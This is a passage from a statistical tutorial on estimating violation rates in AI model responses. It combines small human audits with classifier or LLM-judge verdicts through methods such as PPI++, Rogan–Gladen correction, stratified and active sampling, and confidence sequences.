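Chen and colleagues prove this ordering for large samples. PPI++ with the best weight ties for first with maximum likelihood and a third estimator they build from the "efficient influence function". PPI comes next and Rogan–Gladen is last, and those two tie only if the classifier is perfect. The ordering does not include the estimate from human labels alone, which comes second in the example.

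An estimator's influence function measures how much each observation moves the estimate away from the true rate. In a large sample, the estimate's error is roughly the average of these values, so its variance is roughly the variance of one value divided by the number of observations. The efficient estimator is the one whose influence function has the smallest variance, and no well-behaved estimator can be more precise in large samples without outside information.

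For this problem, every response contributes μ(V) − θ, where μ(V) is the probability that a response with verdict V is a violation. An audited response also contributes (N/m)(Y − μ(V)), where N is the total number of responses, here 101,000. The audit puts μ at 0.267 for a flag and 0.004 for a pass. Dividing the pushes by N shows how much single responses matter:

- An unlabelled flag raises the estimate by about 0.00025 points.
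- An audited false alarm lowers it by about 0.03 points.
- An audited violation that the classifier flagged raises it by about 0.07 points.
- An audited violation that the classifier missed raises it by about 0.10 points, 400 times as much as an unlabelled flag.

Chen and colleagues estimate the violation rate by averaging this function, μ(V), over all responses and adding the average leftover error in the audit. With yes-or-no verdicts, this average error is zero and the estimate is again 1.87%, the same as that of PPI++. The two estimates can differ when the classifier gives scores or ratings. In a simulation with three-level ratings, more flexible fits gave narrower intervals than the straight-line fit of PPI++ when the relation between rating and truth was nonlinear.

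### The size of the difference

Chen and colleagues simulated sets of 2,000 responses with true rates from 10% to 90% and judges whose sensitivity and specificity were 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Humans labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of each set (about 20, 100 or 200 responses). The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times and calculated 90% intervals.

All the corrections produced intervals with coverage near or above 90%. Where sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When both were 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. Rogan–Gladen was also noticeably biased with only 20 labels, because one of the two classes may then contain about three responses, too few to estimate the classifier's error rate on that class reliably.

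None of these settings has rare violations. In theory, though, the Rogan–Gladen interval for a large sample is 1/ρ times as wide as the PPI++ interval, where ρ is the correlation between human labels and the classifier's verdicts. In the running example, ρ is 0.445, so the Rogan–Gladen interval is a little over twice as wide.

They then tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. Each of three data sets compared Claude Opus 4 with another model and held 414 to 494 votes. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges. A random 10% of the votes served as the audit, and the researchers repeated the split 1,000 times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average widths of the 90% intervals were:

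| Method | Interval width |
|---|---|
| PPI++, maximum likelihood, efficient influence function | 0.27–0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but only because they covered most of the scale.

The comparison does not include estimates from human labels alone. By the ordinary formula, the 41 to 49 votes in each audit would have given 90% intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than those from the best correction. The judges were too weak to help much, because at their J values of 0.14 to 0.46, PPI++ could have removed only about 2% to 22% of the variance. So the test is good evidence for how the corrections rank, but it does not show that using a judge was worthwhile there.

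### When the violation rate has changed

In the lay summary on their ICML 2026 conference page, Chen and colleagues call the PPI approach "often, though not always, more reliable". The most important exception is when the audit comes from a different population than the responses being evaluated. Human labels are expensive, so evaluators tend to collect one audit and reuse it for new batches of responses with different violation rates. Lee and colleagues choose Rogan–Gladen because of this mismatch, although they acknowledge that its variance can be higher.

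Suppose the same classifier flags 12% of a new batch of 100,000 responses a month later, and the developer has only the old audit. The audited-share estimator, which counts each flag as 0.267 of a violation and each pass as 0.004, gives 0.12 × 0.267 + 0.88 × 0.004 = 3.6%. PPI subtracts the old overcount of 4.0 points and gives 8.0%. Rogan–Gladen gives (12 − 4.49)/0.755 = 9.9%.

Lee and colleagues describe what each estimate requires. The table adds a third column, which shows how much of a real change in the violation rate would appear in each estimate if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

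| Estimate | What must hold | Share of the change that shows up | New batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | False alarms equal misses in the new batch | 76% | 12.0% |
| Human labels alone | Same violation rate as in the audit | 0% | 2.0% |
| Audited shares | Same share of violations among flags, and among passes | 20% | 3.6% |
| PPI | Same average error | 76% | 8.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Same sensitivity and specificity | 100% | 9.9% |

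PPI++ and maximum likelihood belong in the same group as the audited shares. With the weight of 0.26 from the old audit, PPI++ gives 2.0 + 0.26 × 6.0 = 3.6%. The small weight made PPI++ precise on a matching audit, but here it keeps the estimate close to the old rate.

The 95% interval runs from about 2.2% to 5.0% for the audited shares and from about 7.2% to 12.7% for Rogan–Gladen. They cannot both be right, but neither one alone reveals a problem. The main source of Rogan–Gladen's uncertainty has also changed: at a rate near 10%, about two thirds of its variance comes from the sensitivity, which is still estimated from 20 violations.

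Lee and colleagues simulated such a change for a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9. They held the true rate in the scored set at 50% and varied it in the audit from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout. With an audit rate of 25%, the formulas give 25% for the human-only estimate, 32% for the audited shares and 40% for PPI. PPI is then as far from the true 50% as the raw count of 60%. The simulation held the judge's error rates fixed, so it doesn't show how often real judges' error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or the type of prompt could change them.

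A small change in the violation rate does not justify switching from PPI++ to Rogan–Gladen. In the running example, PPI++ misses about 80% of any change, but its standard error is less than half that of Rogan–Gladen, so its mean squared error stays lower until the true rate has moved about one percentage point from the audited 2%. Its confidence interval becomes unreliable sooner. After a one-point move, the bias is about two standard errors and coverage has fallen to roughly 50%.

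### What kind of change it was

The Rogan–Gladen estimate of 9.9% is correct under prior probability shift, in which the violation rate changes while the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This could happen if more users began attempting the same kinds of misuse as before, in the same proportions.

Under covariate shift, the mix of responses changes, but each response would still get the same human label. The classifier's overall error rates are averages over the mix, so they can change even though the classifier has not. Suppose the audit's 4.5% false-positive rate combined a rate of 3% on English responses with 15% on responses in other languages, which made up one in eight. If half of the new batch is in other languages, the batch's overall false-positive rate is about 9%. With the sensitivity still at 0.80, the corrected violation rate is (12 − 9)/(0.80 − 0.09) =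 4.2% instead of 9.9%.

Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the responses into groups, such as short and long, estimating the error rates and correcting the violation rate within each group, and then averaging the corrected rates. In the language example, this would leave about 120 harmless responses for estimating the false-positive rate outside English. Uncertainty in the false-positive rates alone would then give the 4.2% estimate a standard error of more than 2 percentage points.

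Grouping cannot help with a kind of response missing from the audit. If the new batch includes a form of misuse that the classifier often misses, lowering overall sensitivity to 0.50, the same 12% flagged rate implies a true rate of 16.5%. If instead a new kind of harmless request has raised the false-positive rate to 10.6%, the true rate is still 2%. No formula applied to the old audit can distinguish these cases.

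Concept shift occurs when the same response would get a different label than before. For example, the developer might rewrite the rule to ban violence in fiction. The old labels then reflect the old rule, so all the corrections estimate the violation rate under that rule. The developer can keep the audited responses but must have people label them again under the new rule.

The audited shares can also be the right choice for a batch with a different flagged rate. Suppose a monitoring system keeps every flagged response but only a random 47% of those that pass. The flagged rate rises from 6% to 12%, but a flagged response is as likely to be a violation as before. The violation rate in the stored batch is then 3.6%. Rogan–Gladen gives the wrong estimate because selecting responses by their verdict has changed the classifier's sensitivity within the batch.

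If the developer doesn't know why the flagged rate rose, they can label a random 200 responses from the new batch as a quick check. About 7 of them should be violations if the violation rate is 3.6%, and about 20 if it is 9.9%. Two hundred labels are too few to tell 8.0% from 9.9%, but enough to tell whether most of the new flags are false alarms. Some methods estimate the new rate without any new labels, but they require further assumptions.

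### When the classifier is worth using

With a matching audit, the developer can always ignore the classifier and report the human labels. By the large-sample condition that Lee and colleagues derived for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, Rogan–Gladen is more precise than those labels only at these true rates:

| Sensitivity and specificity | True violation rate |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | None |
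| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6.3% to 93.7% |
| 0.98 | 2.2% to 97.8% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% to 99.0% |

For rare violations, the judge's error rate has to be about as low as the violation rate. Few judges could meet this condition when the violation rate is 2%, let alone 0.1%. When sensitivity and specificity differ, the condition amounts to ρ² being at least one half. In the running example, ρ² is 0.20.

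Lee and colleagues checked seven current judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, so whether a judge is accurate enough also depends on the task.

PPI++ faces no such threshold in large samples, because it can set the weight to zero and fall back on the human labels. In the running example, Rogan–Gladen turns 1,000 labels into the equivalent of about 240, whereas PPI++ makes them worth about 1,240. In effect it averages the two estimates, giving 80% of the weight to the human rate of 2.0% and 20% to the Rogan–Gladen rate of 1.34%, which comes to 1.87%. (With only a few dozen labels, estimating the weight adds noise of its own and the guarantee no longer holds.)

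Outside information can change this ranking. Pooling 9,020 harmless responses from earlier audits cut Rogan–Gladen's standard error to 0.33 points, below PPI++'s 0.40. If the developer trusts the older data, combining the estimates is again the best choice. Weighting the human rate and the pooled Rogan–Gladen rate by their precision gives about 1.6%, with a standard error of 0.26 points.

Choi and colleagues compared direct and judge-assisted auditing on two sets of exam questions with known answers. Each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven, making 56 pairs per benchmark. To reach the same precision as a direct audit, Rogan–Gladen would need fewer labels for only 6 of the 56 pairs on the text questions of MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images.

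The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, with a ratio of 1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5 had a ratio of 0.25, so a judge-assisted audit would need four times as many labels as a direct one. These figures are favourable to the judge because they assume that the evaluator already knows the best mix of correct and incorrect answers to label and can find such answers without extra work.

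But the study tested only Rogan–Gladen, and a judge with a low ratio can still be useful with another correction. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 had a sensitivity of 0.844, a false-positive rate of 0.402 and an accuracy of 0.700, which implies that about 41% of the answers it judged were correct. With those figures, Rogan–Gladen would need about four times as many labels as a direct audit, while PPI++ would need about a fifth fewer than the audit.

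The verdicts also cost money. Choi and colleagues calculated how much a human label must cost before using the judge saves money. For the six MMLU-Pro pairs that saved any labels, this break-even price ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 per label, and it was highest for the pairs that saved very few.

The same reasoning applies to PPI++. In the running example, 100,000 verdicts save about 240 labels, so buying them saves money only if a label costs more than about 420 times as much as a verdict. Scoring only 10,000 responses would still save about 220 labels, and the break-even ratio would fall to about 45. If the developer has no other use for the verdicts, scoring the remaining 90,000 responses is probably a waste of money.

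### A short guide

| Audit | Circumstances | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the same population | Enough violations to estimate the weight | PPI++ or maximum likelihood |
| Random sample of the same population | Only a few violations in the audit | Human labels alone, with an exact interval |
| Earlier or different population | Sensitivity and specificity plausibly unchanged, and J clearly above zero | Rogan–Gladen |
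| Earlier or different population | The mix of known groups has changed | Rogan–Gladen within each group, weighted by the new mix |
| Population before selection | The classifier's verdict decided which responses to keep | Audited shares, applied to the new flagged rate |
| Any | New kinds of response | A new audit |
| Any | A new rule | The old audit with new labels, then the row that fits |

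## Choosing which responses to label when violations are rare

At a true rate of 0.1%, a random audit of 1,000 responses contains one violation on average, and 37% of such audits contain none. Sensitivity can't be usefully estimated from one violation, because the estimate could only be 0% or 100%. The running classifier would flag about 46 of the 1,000 responses, and about 45 of those flags would be false alarms. The developer would need to label about 10,000 random responses to collect ten violations.

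*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) describes the same problem in record linkage, where only one item in a million may belong to the class of interest. Most existing methods there either give poor estimates or cost too much. Marchant uses importance sampling, which draws informative items more often and then weights them to correct for the uneven sampling. In an audit, the simplest way to do this is to use the classifier's label to decide which responses to draw more often.

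### Sampling flagged and passed responses separately

In a stratified audit, the developer divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. In the running example the strata are the 5,500 flagged responses and the 94,500 that passed. The estimator multiplies each group's share of the population by the share of violations in its audited sample, and adds the results:

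θ̂ = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

Here p is the flagged rate, a is the share of violations among the audited flags (the precision), and b is the share among the audited passes. If people label A flagged and B passed responses, the variance is

Var(θ̂) = p²·a(1 − a)/A + (1 − p)²·b(1 − b)/B.

This treats the 100,000 responses as the whole population. If they are a sample from a longer stream of traffic, the extra standard error is only about 0.02 points.

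One more flagged label reduces the first term by about p²·a(1 − a)/A², and one more passed label reduces the second term in the same way. At the best division of labels these two reductions are equal, because otherwise the developer could gain by moving a label from one group to the other. Solving for A and B gives the rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934:

A : B = p·√(a(1 − a)) : (1 − p)·√(b(1 − b)).

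A group gets more labels if it is larger or if its responses are more evenly split between violations and non-violations. To use the rule, the developer needs rough values of a and b, and can take 26.7% and 0.43% from the first audit. The ratio is then 0.0243 to 0.0615, so out of 1,000 labels, 283 go to flagged responses and 717 to passed ones.

| Division of 1,000 labels | Flagged | Passed | Expected violations (flagged + passed) | Standard error (points) |
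|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audit, human labels alone | 60 | 940 | 16 + 4 | 0.44 |
| In proportion to group size | 55 | 945 | 15 + 4 | 0.38 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 133 + 2 | 0.30 |
| Neyman | 283 | 717 | 75 + 3 | 0.27 |

The first row shows the counts from the first audit. The developer would need about 2,500 labels to reach a standard error of 0.27 points with a simple random sample. The proportional division does about as well as PPI++ did on the random audit, because both use the verdict only to correct for the mix of flags and passes. The rest of the improvement comes from labelling more of the flags.

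An equal split works well here by luck, but it can do worse than a simple random sample. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's exam answers by the confidence the model reported and simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers per group, 2.46 with proportional numbers, and 2.41 with Neyman's rule and the true variances. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Most answers fell into a few confidence groups, so the equal split used many labels on groups that hardly affected the total.

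### Why a balanced audit needs weights

Suppose the developer chooses the equal split and people find 133 violations among the 500 flagged responses and 2 among the 500 that passed. Violations make up 13.5% of the audited responses, about seven times the true share, because half of the audited responses were flagged. Each labeled response that was flagged represents 5,500/500 = 11 responses in the population, and each one that passed represents 94,500/500 = 189. With these weights, the estimated violation rate is 0.055 × 133/500 + 0.945 × 2/500 = 1.84%.

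The classifier's apparent performance changes just as much:

| Measure | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Agreement with human labels | 63.1% | 95.6% |
| Sensitivity | 98.5% | 79.5% |
| Specificity | 57.6% | 95.9% |

The raw agreement of 63.1% understates the classifier's accuracy. It depends mostly on how many flagged responses the developer chose to label, and labeling fewer would have given a higher figure for the same classifier. The unweighted sensitivity is too high because it counts the two missed violations as only two responses, when they represent 378. Precision needs no weights because it concerns only the flagged group.

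Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias. It arises when a test result influences which patients receive the definitive examination, and researchers then analyse the examined patients as if they were a random sample.

### Auditing only the flagged responses

Reviewing flagged responses turns up many violations for the effort. If the developer labelled all 5,500 flagged responses and found that 26.7% were violations, flagged violations would make up 1.47% of all responses. The overall violation rate would be at least that high, but the labels contain no information about the 94,500 responses that passed.

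Choi and colleagues give a formula for the lowest and highest violation rates consistent with such labels, without further assumptions. The lowest rate, here 1.5%, occurs if none of the unlabelled responses are violations, and the highest, 96%, occurs if all of them are.

The developer could narrow this range by taking a sensitivity measured elsewhere and dividing 1.47% by it. A sensitivity of 0.80 gives 1.8%, and a sensitivity of 0.50 gives 2.9%. But measuring sensitivity requires looking for violations among responses the classifier passed.

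### The few violations that the classifier missed

With 283 flagged and 717 passed responses labelled, about 72% of the estimate's variance comes from the passed group, where labellers should find only about three violations. If they find 75 violations in the flagged group and 3 in the passed group, the estimate is 1.85%. Each violation in the passed group adds 0.13 points to that estimate, compared with 0.02 points for each one in the flagged group. Finding one violation in the passed group instead of three, which could easily happen by chance, would lower the estimate to 1.59%. The developer should have every violation found in the passed group checked, because labellers who wrongly mark 1% of harmless responses as violations would add about seven false violations to the three real ones.

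The usual normal interval fails with counts this small. For 3 violations in 717 responses, it runs from −0.05% to 0.89%. An exact binomial interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which only 2.5% of samples would contain 3 or fewer violations, and its lower limit is the rate at which only 2.5% would contain 3 or more. Those limits are 1.22% and 0.09%, so the normal interval's upper limit greatly understates how many violations the classifier could have missed.

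If people find no violations among the passes, the normal interval has zero width. The exact calculation still works. At a violation rate b, the chance of finding none in B responses is (1 − b)ᴮ, and setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of approximately

−ln(0.05)/B ≈ 3/B.

This is the rule of three. Zero violations in 717 passed responses still allow a rate of about 0.4% in that group, with one-sided confidence of 95%. (For the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, the 3 becomes 3.7.)

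Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study searches for many kinds of event at once. With M kinds, an upper limit that holds for all the unseen kinds together is ln(M/0.05)/B. A developer who checked the 717 passes for 20 kinds of violation could claim only that the rate of each unseen kind is below about 0.84%. Colombi and colleagues warn that the limit fails too often if M is set to the number of kinds that did not turn up, because the choice of which kinds to count then depends on the data.

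The developer still needs one interval for the overall rate. A simple method with guaranteed coverage is to calculate an exact 97.5% interval for each group, weight the limits by group size and add them. This gives 1.2% to 3.1%, which is no narrower than the exact interval for the original 20 violations in 1,000. The interval is wider than necessary because it allows for both groups' rates being at their extremes at once. The developer can instead draw each group's rate from the beta distributions used earlier for error rates and add the weighted draws, which gives about 1.5% to 2.7%. The normal interval of 1.3% to 2.4% is slightly narrower, but its upper limit is too low.

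When violations are even rarer, stratifying helps less than the drop in standard error suggests. At a true rate of 0.1%, the best division is about 303 flags and 697 passes, which lowers the standard error from 0.10 to 0.06 points. People would find about five violations among the flags, enough to show that the rate is well above zero. But 86% of such audits would find none among the passes, and finding none in 697 is still consistent with missed violations in 0.4% of all responses, four times the true rate. The upper limit on the overall violation rate would be close to 0.5%, as it would be for a simple random audit that found one violation. To show that fewer than 0.1% of passed responses are violations, the developer needs about 3,000 labels from that group and no violations among them. A better classifier makes that result more likely but does not reduce the number of labels needed.

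### Dividing the responses by score

If the classifier gives scores, the developer can form more than two groups. For the four score bands used earlier, Neyman's rule assigns 135, 171, 243 and 451 labels, from the highest-scoring band to the lowest. The planned standard error is 0.21 points, compared with 0.27 for two groups.

That plan depends on the lowest band, where the first audit found a single violation in 850 responses. The true share could still be 0.5%, which would make the standard error 0.32 points. The band looked uniform, possibly because violations there are hard to find, and the rule therefore gave it fewer labels.

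Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found this problem in real evaluations. They replayed audits on three sets of human preference votes and on 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. Their reference method divided responses into ten score bins, sampled each in proportion to its size and took a weighted average of the human labels. Giving some bins more than their proportional share of labels sometimes reduced the error substantially, but increased it where human judgments varied among responses with confident scores.

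Liu and colleagues recommend the proportional design as a starting point. Their advice only partly applies to rare violations, because preference votes split far more evenly. In the running example, a proportional division has a standard error of 0.38 points instead of 0.27, which gives up much of the possible gain. A reasonable compromise is to use the verdict-based split but give the passed group somewhat more labels than it would get under Neyman's rule.

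### Learning the allocation from a pilot

A developer without an earlier audit can label a small pilot sample and use it to decide how to divide the remaining labels among groups of responses. Choi and colleagues describe a design that uses ten pilot labels per group. They add half a violation and half a harmless response to each group's count so that no group appears perfectly uniform.

Ten labels give little information about rare violations. The pilot would usually contain no violations from the passed group, and the half violation added to the count would make that group's violation share look like 4.5% instead of 0.43%. The developer would then put nearly 90% of the remaining labels in that group, and the standard error would be about 0.31 percentage points, slightly worse than with an equal split.

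Pooling the pilot labels with the later ones also causes bias. If the pilot happens to contain few violations, the group gets few further labels and the low result has a large influence on the average. If the pilot contains many, the group gets more labels, which dilute the high result. The pooled rate is therefore too low on average when violations are rare. Choi and colleagues avoid this by counting each pilot response only for itself and using the later sample to estimate the rest of the group:

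estimated group share = [X + (N − k)·r]/N.

Here N is the size of the group, k is the number of pilot labels, X is the number of violations among them, and r is the share of violations in the later sample.

Liu and colleagues tested a version that used an allocation between the pilot's and the one implied by the scores alone. With pooled labels, this gave lower error than the score-based allocation for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems. But the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88.09% to 93.54% of the time. On the preference data, the method improved only one of eight configurations.

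### Stratifying and correcting together

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply PPI++ separately within each group. Their estimate of a rate is

θ̂ = Σ Wⱼ·[Ȳⱼ + λⱼ(V̄ⱼ,ₙ − V̄ⱼ,ₘ)],

where Wⱼ is the population share of group j and λⱼ is the weight on the classifier in that group. Their motivating case is a judge that can easily check an answer about the capital of France but struggles with the best way to cook a hamburger. A single λ would trust it too little on the first kind of question and too much on the second. In large samples, the variance of the stratified estimate of a mean is never higher than that of PPI++, even if the groups share one λ and the developer samples them in proportion to size.

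This correction adds nothing if the developer has already grouped the responses by verdict, because all verdicts within a group are then the same and the bracketed difference V̄ⱼ,ₙ − V̄ⱼ,ₘ is zero whatever λⱼ is. It can help if the groups are languages or topics, or if scores still vary within a group. Liu and colleagues found little useful variation left after they had formed ten score bins, and the best possible fixed correction then reduced the mean squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27% in their main comparisons. With few labels per group, noise in the estimated weights could cancel a gain of that size.

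### A separate sampling probability for each response

In the audit with 283 flags and 717 passes, each flagged response had a 5.1% chance of selection and each passed response had a 0.76% chance. Active sampling goes further and gives every response x its own probability π(x). In Zrnic and Candès's *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), this probability is higher where the model is less certain. The estimator is

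θ̂ = (1/n) Σ [fᵢ + (Lᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − fᵢ)],

where fᵢ is the classifier's score for response i, yᵢ is its human label, and Lᵢ is 1 if someone labels it and 0 otherwise. Dividing by πᵢ is inverse-probability weighting: a response with a 1% chance of selection stands for 100 like it. Lᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, so Lᵢ/πᵢ averages 1, the score cancels and the estimate is unbiased. This holds for any scores and any probabilities above zero.

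The best selection probabilities would be proportional to the size of the classifier's error on each response, which nobody knows in advance. Auditors can use the classifier's uncertainty instead, but it is a poor substitute where the classifier is confidently wrong. Suppose a violation has a score near zero and a 0.01% chance of selection. If it is selected, its weight is 10,000, so in a scored set of 100,000 it adds about 10 percentage points to the estimate. Usually nobody labels it, and the estimate and its standard error are both too small.

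A floor under the probabilities limits the damage. The developer can mix uniform and active sampling:

π(x) = τ·m/n + (1 − τ)·m·u(x)/Σu,

where u(x) is the uncertainty score and m is the planned number of labels. With τ = 0.5 and 1,000 labels for 100,000 responses, no probability falls below 0.5%. The largest weight is 200, so a single missed violation adds at most 0.2 points.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) adjusts the mixture to the estimated quality of the uncertainty scores. Liu and colleagues adapted the method to their question-answering data, where it beat uniform sampling within the same procedure for 18 of 19 systems, but beat the simple proportional design for only four. Comparing an active method only with uniform sampling can therefore make it look more useful than it is.

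### A failure on rare card fraud

In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) developed a method that chooses each item to label from everything still unlabelled and updates its prediction model after each label. They tested it on eight data sets. One closely resembles a violation audit, with 223 fraudulent transactions among 142,404 card transactions (0.16%).

With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, or about 3,560, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate this often:

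| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Pro-Active Inference | 64.6% |
| Sequential version of active statistical inference | 82.0% |
| Prediction-powered active testing, a related method | 63.4% |
| PPI with uniform sampling | 92.1% |
| Uniform sampling without predictions | 92.1% |

All three methods that used predictions to choose which cases to label did badly, even with a floor (τ = 0.5). Wu and colleagues suspect that confident mistakes were partly responsible. The initial model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so these methods could easily miss them. If those 39 had little more than the minimum chance of selection, an audit would include an average of about 0.5 of them, and roughly six in ten audits would include none. In those audits, the estimate would tend to be about a sixth too low, and its interval would not account for the missing cases.

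Wu and colleagues exclude the fraud data from their efficiency comparison because a narrow interval is of little use if it misses the true value. On the other seven data sets, coverage was close to 95%. Pro-Active Inference was more efficient than uniform sampling on five of them and less efficient on two, at every audit size. It was less efficient than PPI on three, where updating the model during the audit made its predictions worse. Keeping the initial model fixed removed this disadvantage.

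The fraud result is a strong reason to prefer two or three large strata when violations are rare. With so few strata, the developer can see how many passed responses people labelled and how many violations they found, and can calculate an exact limit from those counts. The same weakness is much harder to notice when there are thousands of different weights.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

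Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the developer fixed the sample size beforehand, so they can mislead when the developer tries to save labelling by working in batches and stopping once the interval is narrow. Suppose the developer labels random responses in batches of 100 and stops when the normal interval is within ±0.5 points. If the true rate is 2%, the first batch has a 13% chance of containing no violations. The interval would then have zero width, so the developer would stop and report a rate of 0%.

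A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each label, that all contain the true rate together with 95% probability. The developer can therefore stop at any point. One way to construct it uses imaginary bets against each candidate rate. For a candidate of 1%, a bettor who thinks the true rate is lower starts with $1 and does the following after each random label:

1. If the response is harmless, multiply the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 1.005.
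2. If it is a violation, multiply the money by 1 − 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.505.
3. If the money ever reaches $40, rule out the candidate.

If the true rate is 1%, the bets are fair and the money stays at $1 on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the money has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching $40, however long the betting continues. The same limit applies to a second bettor, who thinks the true rate is higher, so the procedure wrongly rules out the true rate at most 5% of the time. The interval consists of the candidates that neither bettor has ruled out.

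Keeping the option to stop early requires more labels. With these stakes, the bettor needs 740 harmless labels in a row to rule out a rate of 1%, while an exact two-sided interval needs 368 if the developer chose that number in advance. Better stakes reduce the difference.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidence sequence with stratified sampling, inverse-probability weights and a floor. Its main data set has 33,403 species labels from wildlife monitoring in Kenya. To estimate the share of wrong labels within ±2 points at 95.5% confidence, the method needed a median of 603 expert checks, compared with 814 when it chose records at random. An older confidence sequence needed 4,021, and a normal interval of fixed size needed 1,481 even with the true variance supplied. On two of the other three data sets, however, the normal interval needed only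 about half as many checks as the paper's method.

They also tried a Bayesian method that takes less computation to estimate species diversity from the same Kenyan data. Its intervals contained the true value at the stopping point in 96 of 100 runs, but they contained it at every check in only 71. The intervals would have been less reliable for a developer who watched them and stopped for some other reason, such as a deadline or a welcome result.

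A margin of ±2 points is far too wide for a violation rate near 2%. By the normal formula, a margin of ±0.5 points would take about 3,000 random labels, or about 1,130 with Neyman allocation between flagged and passed responses. A confidence sequence built by betting would probably need more than that, because the few violations in the passed group have large weights and the bets must be kept small to allow for them. If the developer can estimate the required sample size from an earlier audit, fixing it in advance usually takes fewer labels.

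## Estimating the rate in new batches without new labels

A developer who monitors a deployed model gets a new batch of responses every week and would like to keep correcting the counts with the old audit instead of paying for new labels. Forman named this task quantification in 2005. The aim is to learn from a labelled set how to estimate the share of a class in unlabelled sets, where that share may have changed, without needing to know which individual responses belong to the class.

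If the violation rate never changed, the developer could report the audit's 2.0% every week. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes this as the trivial baseline that any real method should beat once the rate changes. Most methods assume a strict form of prior probability shift, in which the violation rate changes but violations and harmless responses each look the way they did before. The method in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) requires only a weaker version, in which the classifier's scores keep the same distribution within each class.

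This example uses the batch from the section on choosing between the corrections. The classifier flagged 12% of its 100,000 responses, and only the old audit is available to correct that rate.

### Counting at one threshold or several

Researchers in this field call the raw count "classify and count", and here it gives 12%. They call the Rogan–Gladen formula "adjusted count", and it gives 9.9%. Adjusted count is unstable when J is small, so Forman chose the classifier's threshold to reduce this instability.

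Suppose the classifier gives scores, and the audit falls into the same four bands as before. Of the 20 violations, 60% scored 0.9 or more, 20% between 0.5 and 0.9, 15% between 0.1 and 0.5, and 5% lower. For harmless responses the shares are 0.8%, 3.7%, 8.9% and 86.6%. If the new batch really contains 9.9% violations of the old kind, its four bands should hold 6.7%, 5.3%, 9.5% and 78.5% of responses. The developer can then calculate the adjusted count at three thresholds:

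| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | J | Flagged in new batch | Adjusted count | Standard error at a true rate of 2% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.8% | 0.59 | 6.7% | 9.9% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 4.5% | 0.76 | 12.0% | 9.9% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 13.4% | 0.82 | 21.5% | 9.9% | 1.3 |

One of Forman's rules picks the threshold with the largest J, which here is the threshold of 0.1. This rule works poorly when violations are rare. At a true rate of 2%, almost all the noise in the estimate comes from the false-positive rate, and the strict threshold is about twice as precise even though it has the smallest J.

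Median sweep calculates the adjusted count at many thresholds instead of choosing one, then takes the median, so a few unstable thresholds have little effect on the estimate. Continuous sweep, from a team at Leiden, replaces the stepwise error rates with smooth curves and averages the estimates over the thresholds.

### Averaging probabilities

If the scores are probabilities, the developer can average them instead of counting flags. Using the audited share of violations in each band (60%, 10%, 3.3% and 0.1%) as the probability for every response in that band gives an average of 5.0% over the new batch, about half the true rate. The estimate is too low because these probabilities are right only for a population with 2% violations, and each should be higher when the rate is higher.

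The adjusted version uses the same formula as adjusted count, but with average probabilities in place of flagged shares. In the audit, the average probability is 38.5% for violations and 1.3% for harmless responses. With unrounded figures, the estimate is (4.96 − 1.255)/(38.51 − 1.255) = 9.9%.

### Matching the distribution of scores

HDy, a method from 2013, uses the whole histogram of scores:

1. Draw one histogram of the scores of audited violations and one of audited harmless responses.
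2. For a candidate rate θ, mix them in the proportions θ and 1 − θ.
3. Measure how far the mixture is from the new batch's histogram.
4. Report the θ with the smallest distance.

The Hellinger distance measures how much the batch and mixture histograms differ. Its square is 1 − Σ√(bₖ·mₖ), where bₖ and mₖ are the shares of the batch and the mixture in band k. The distance is zero when the histograms are identical, as they are in the example with the mixture at 9.9%. A later generalisation, DyS, lets the analyst choose another distance.

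### Updating the rate and the probabilities in turn

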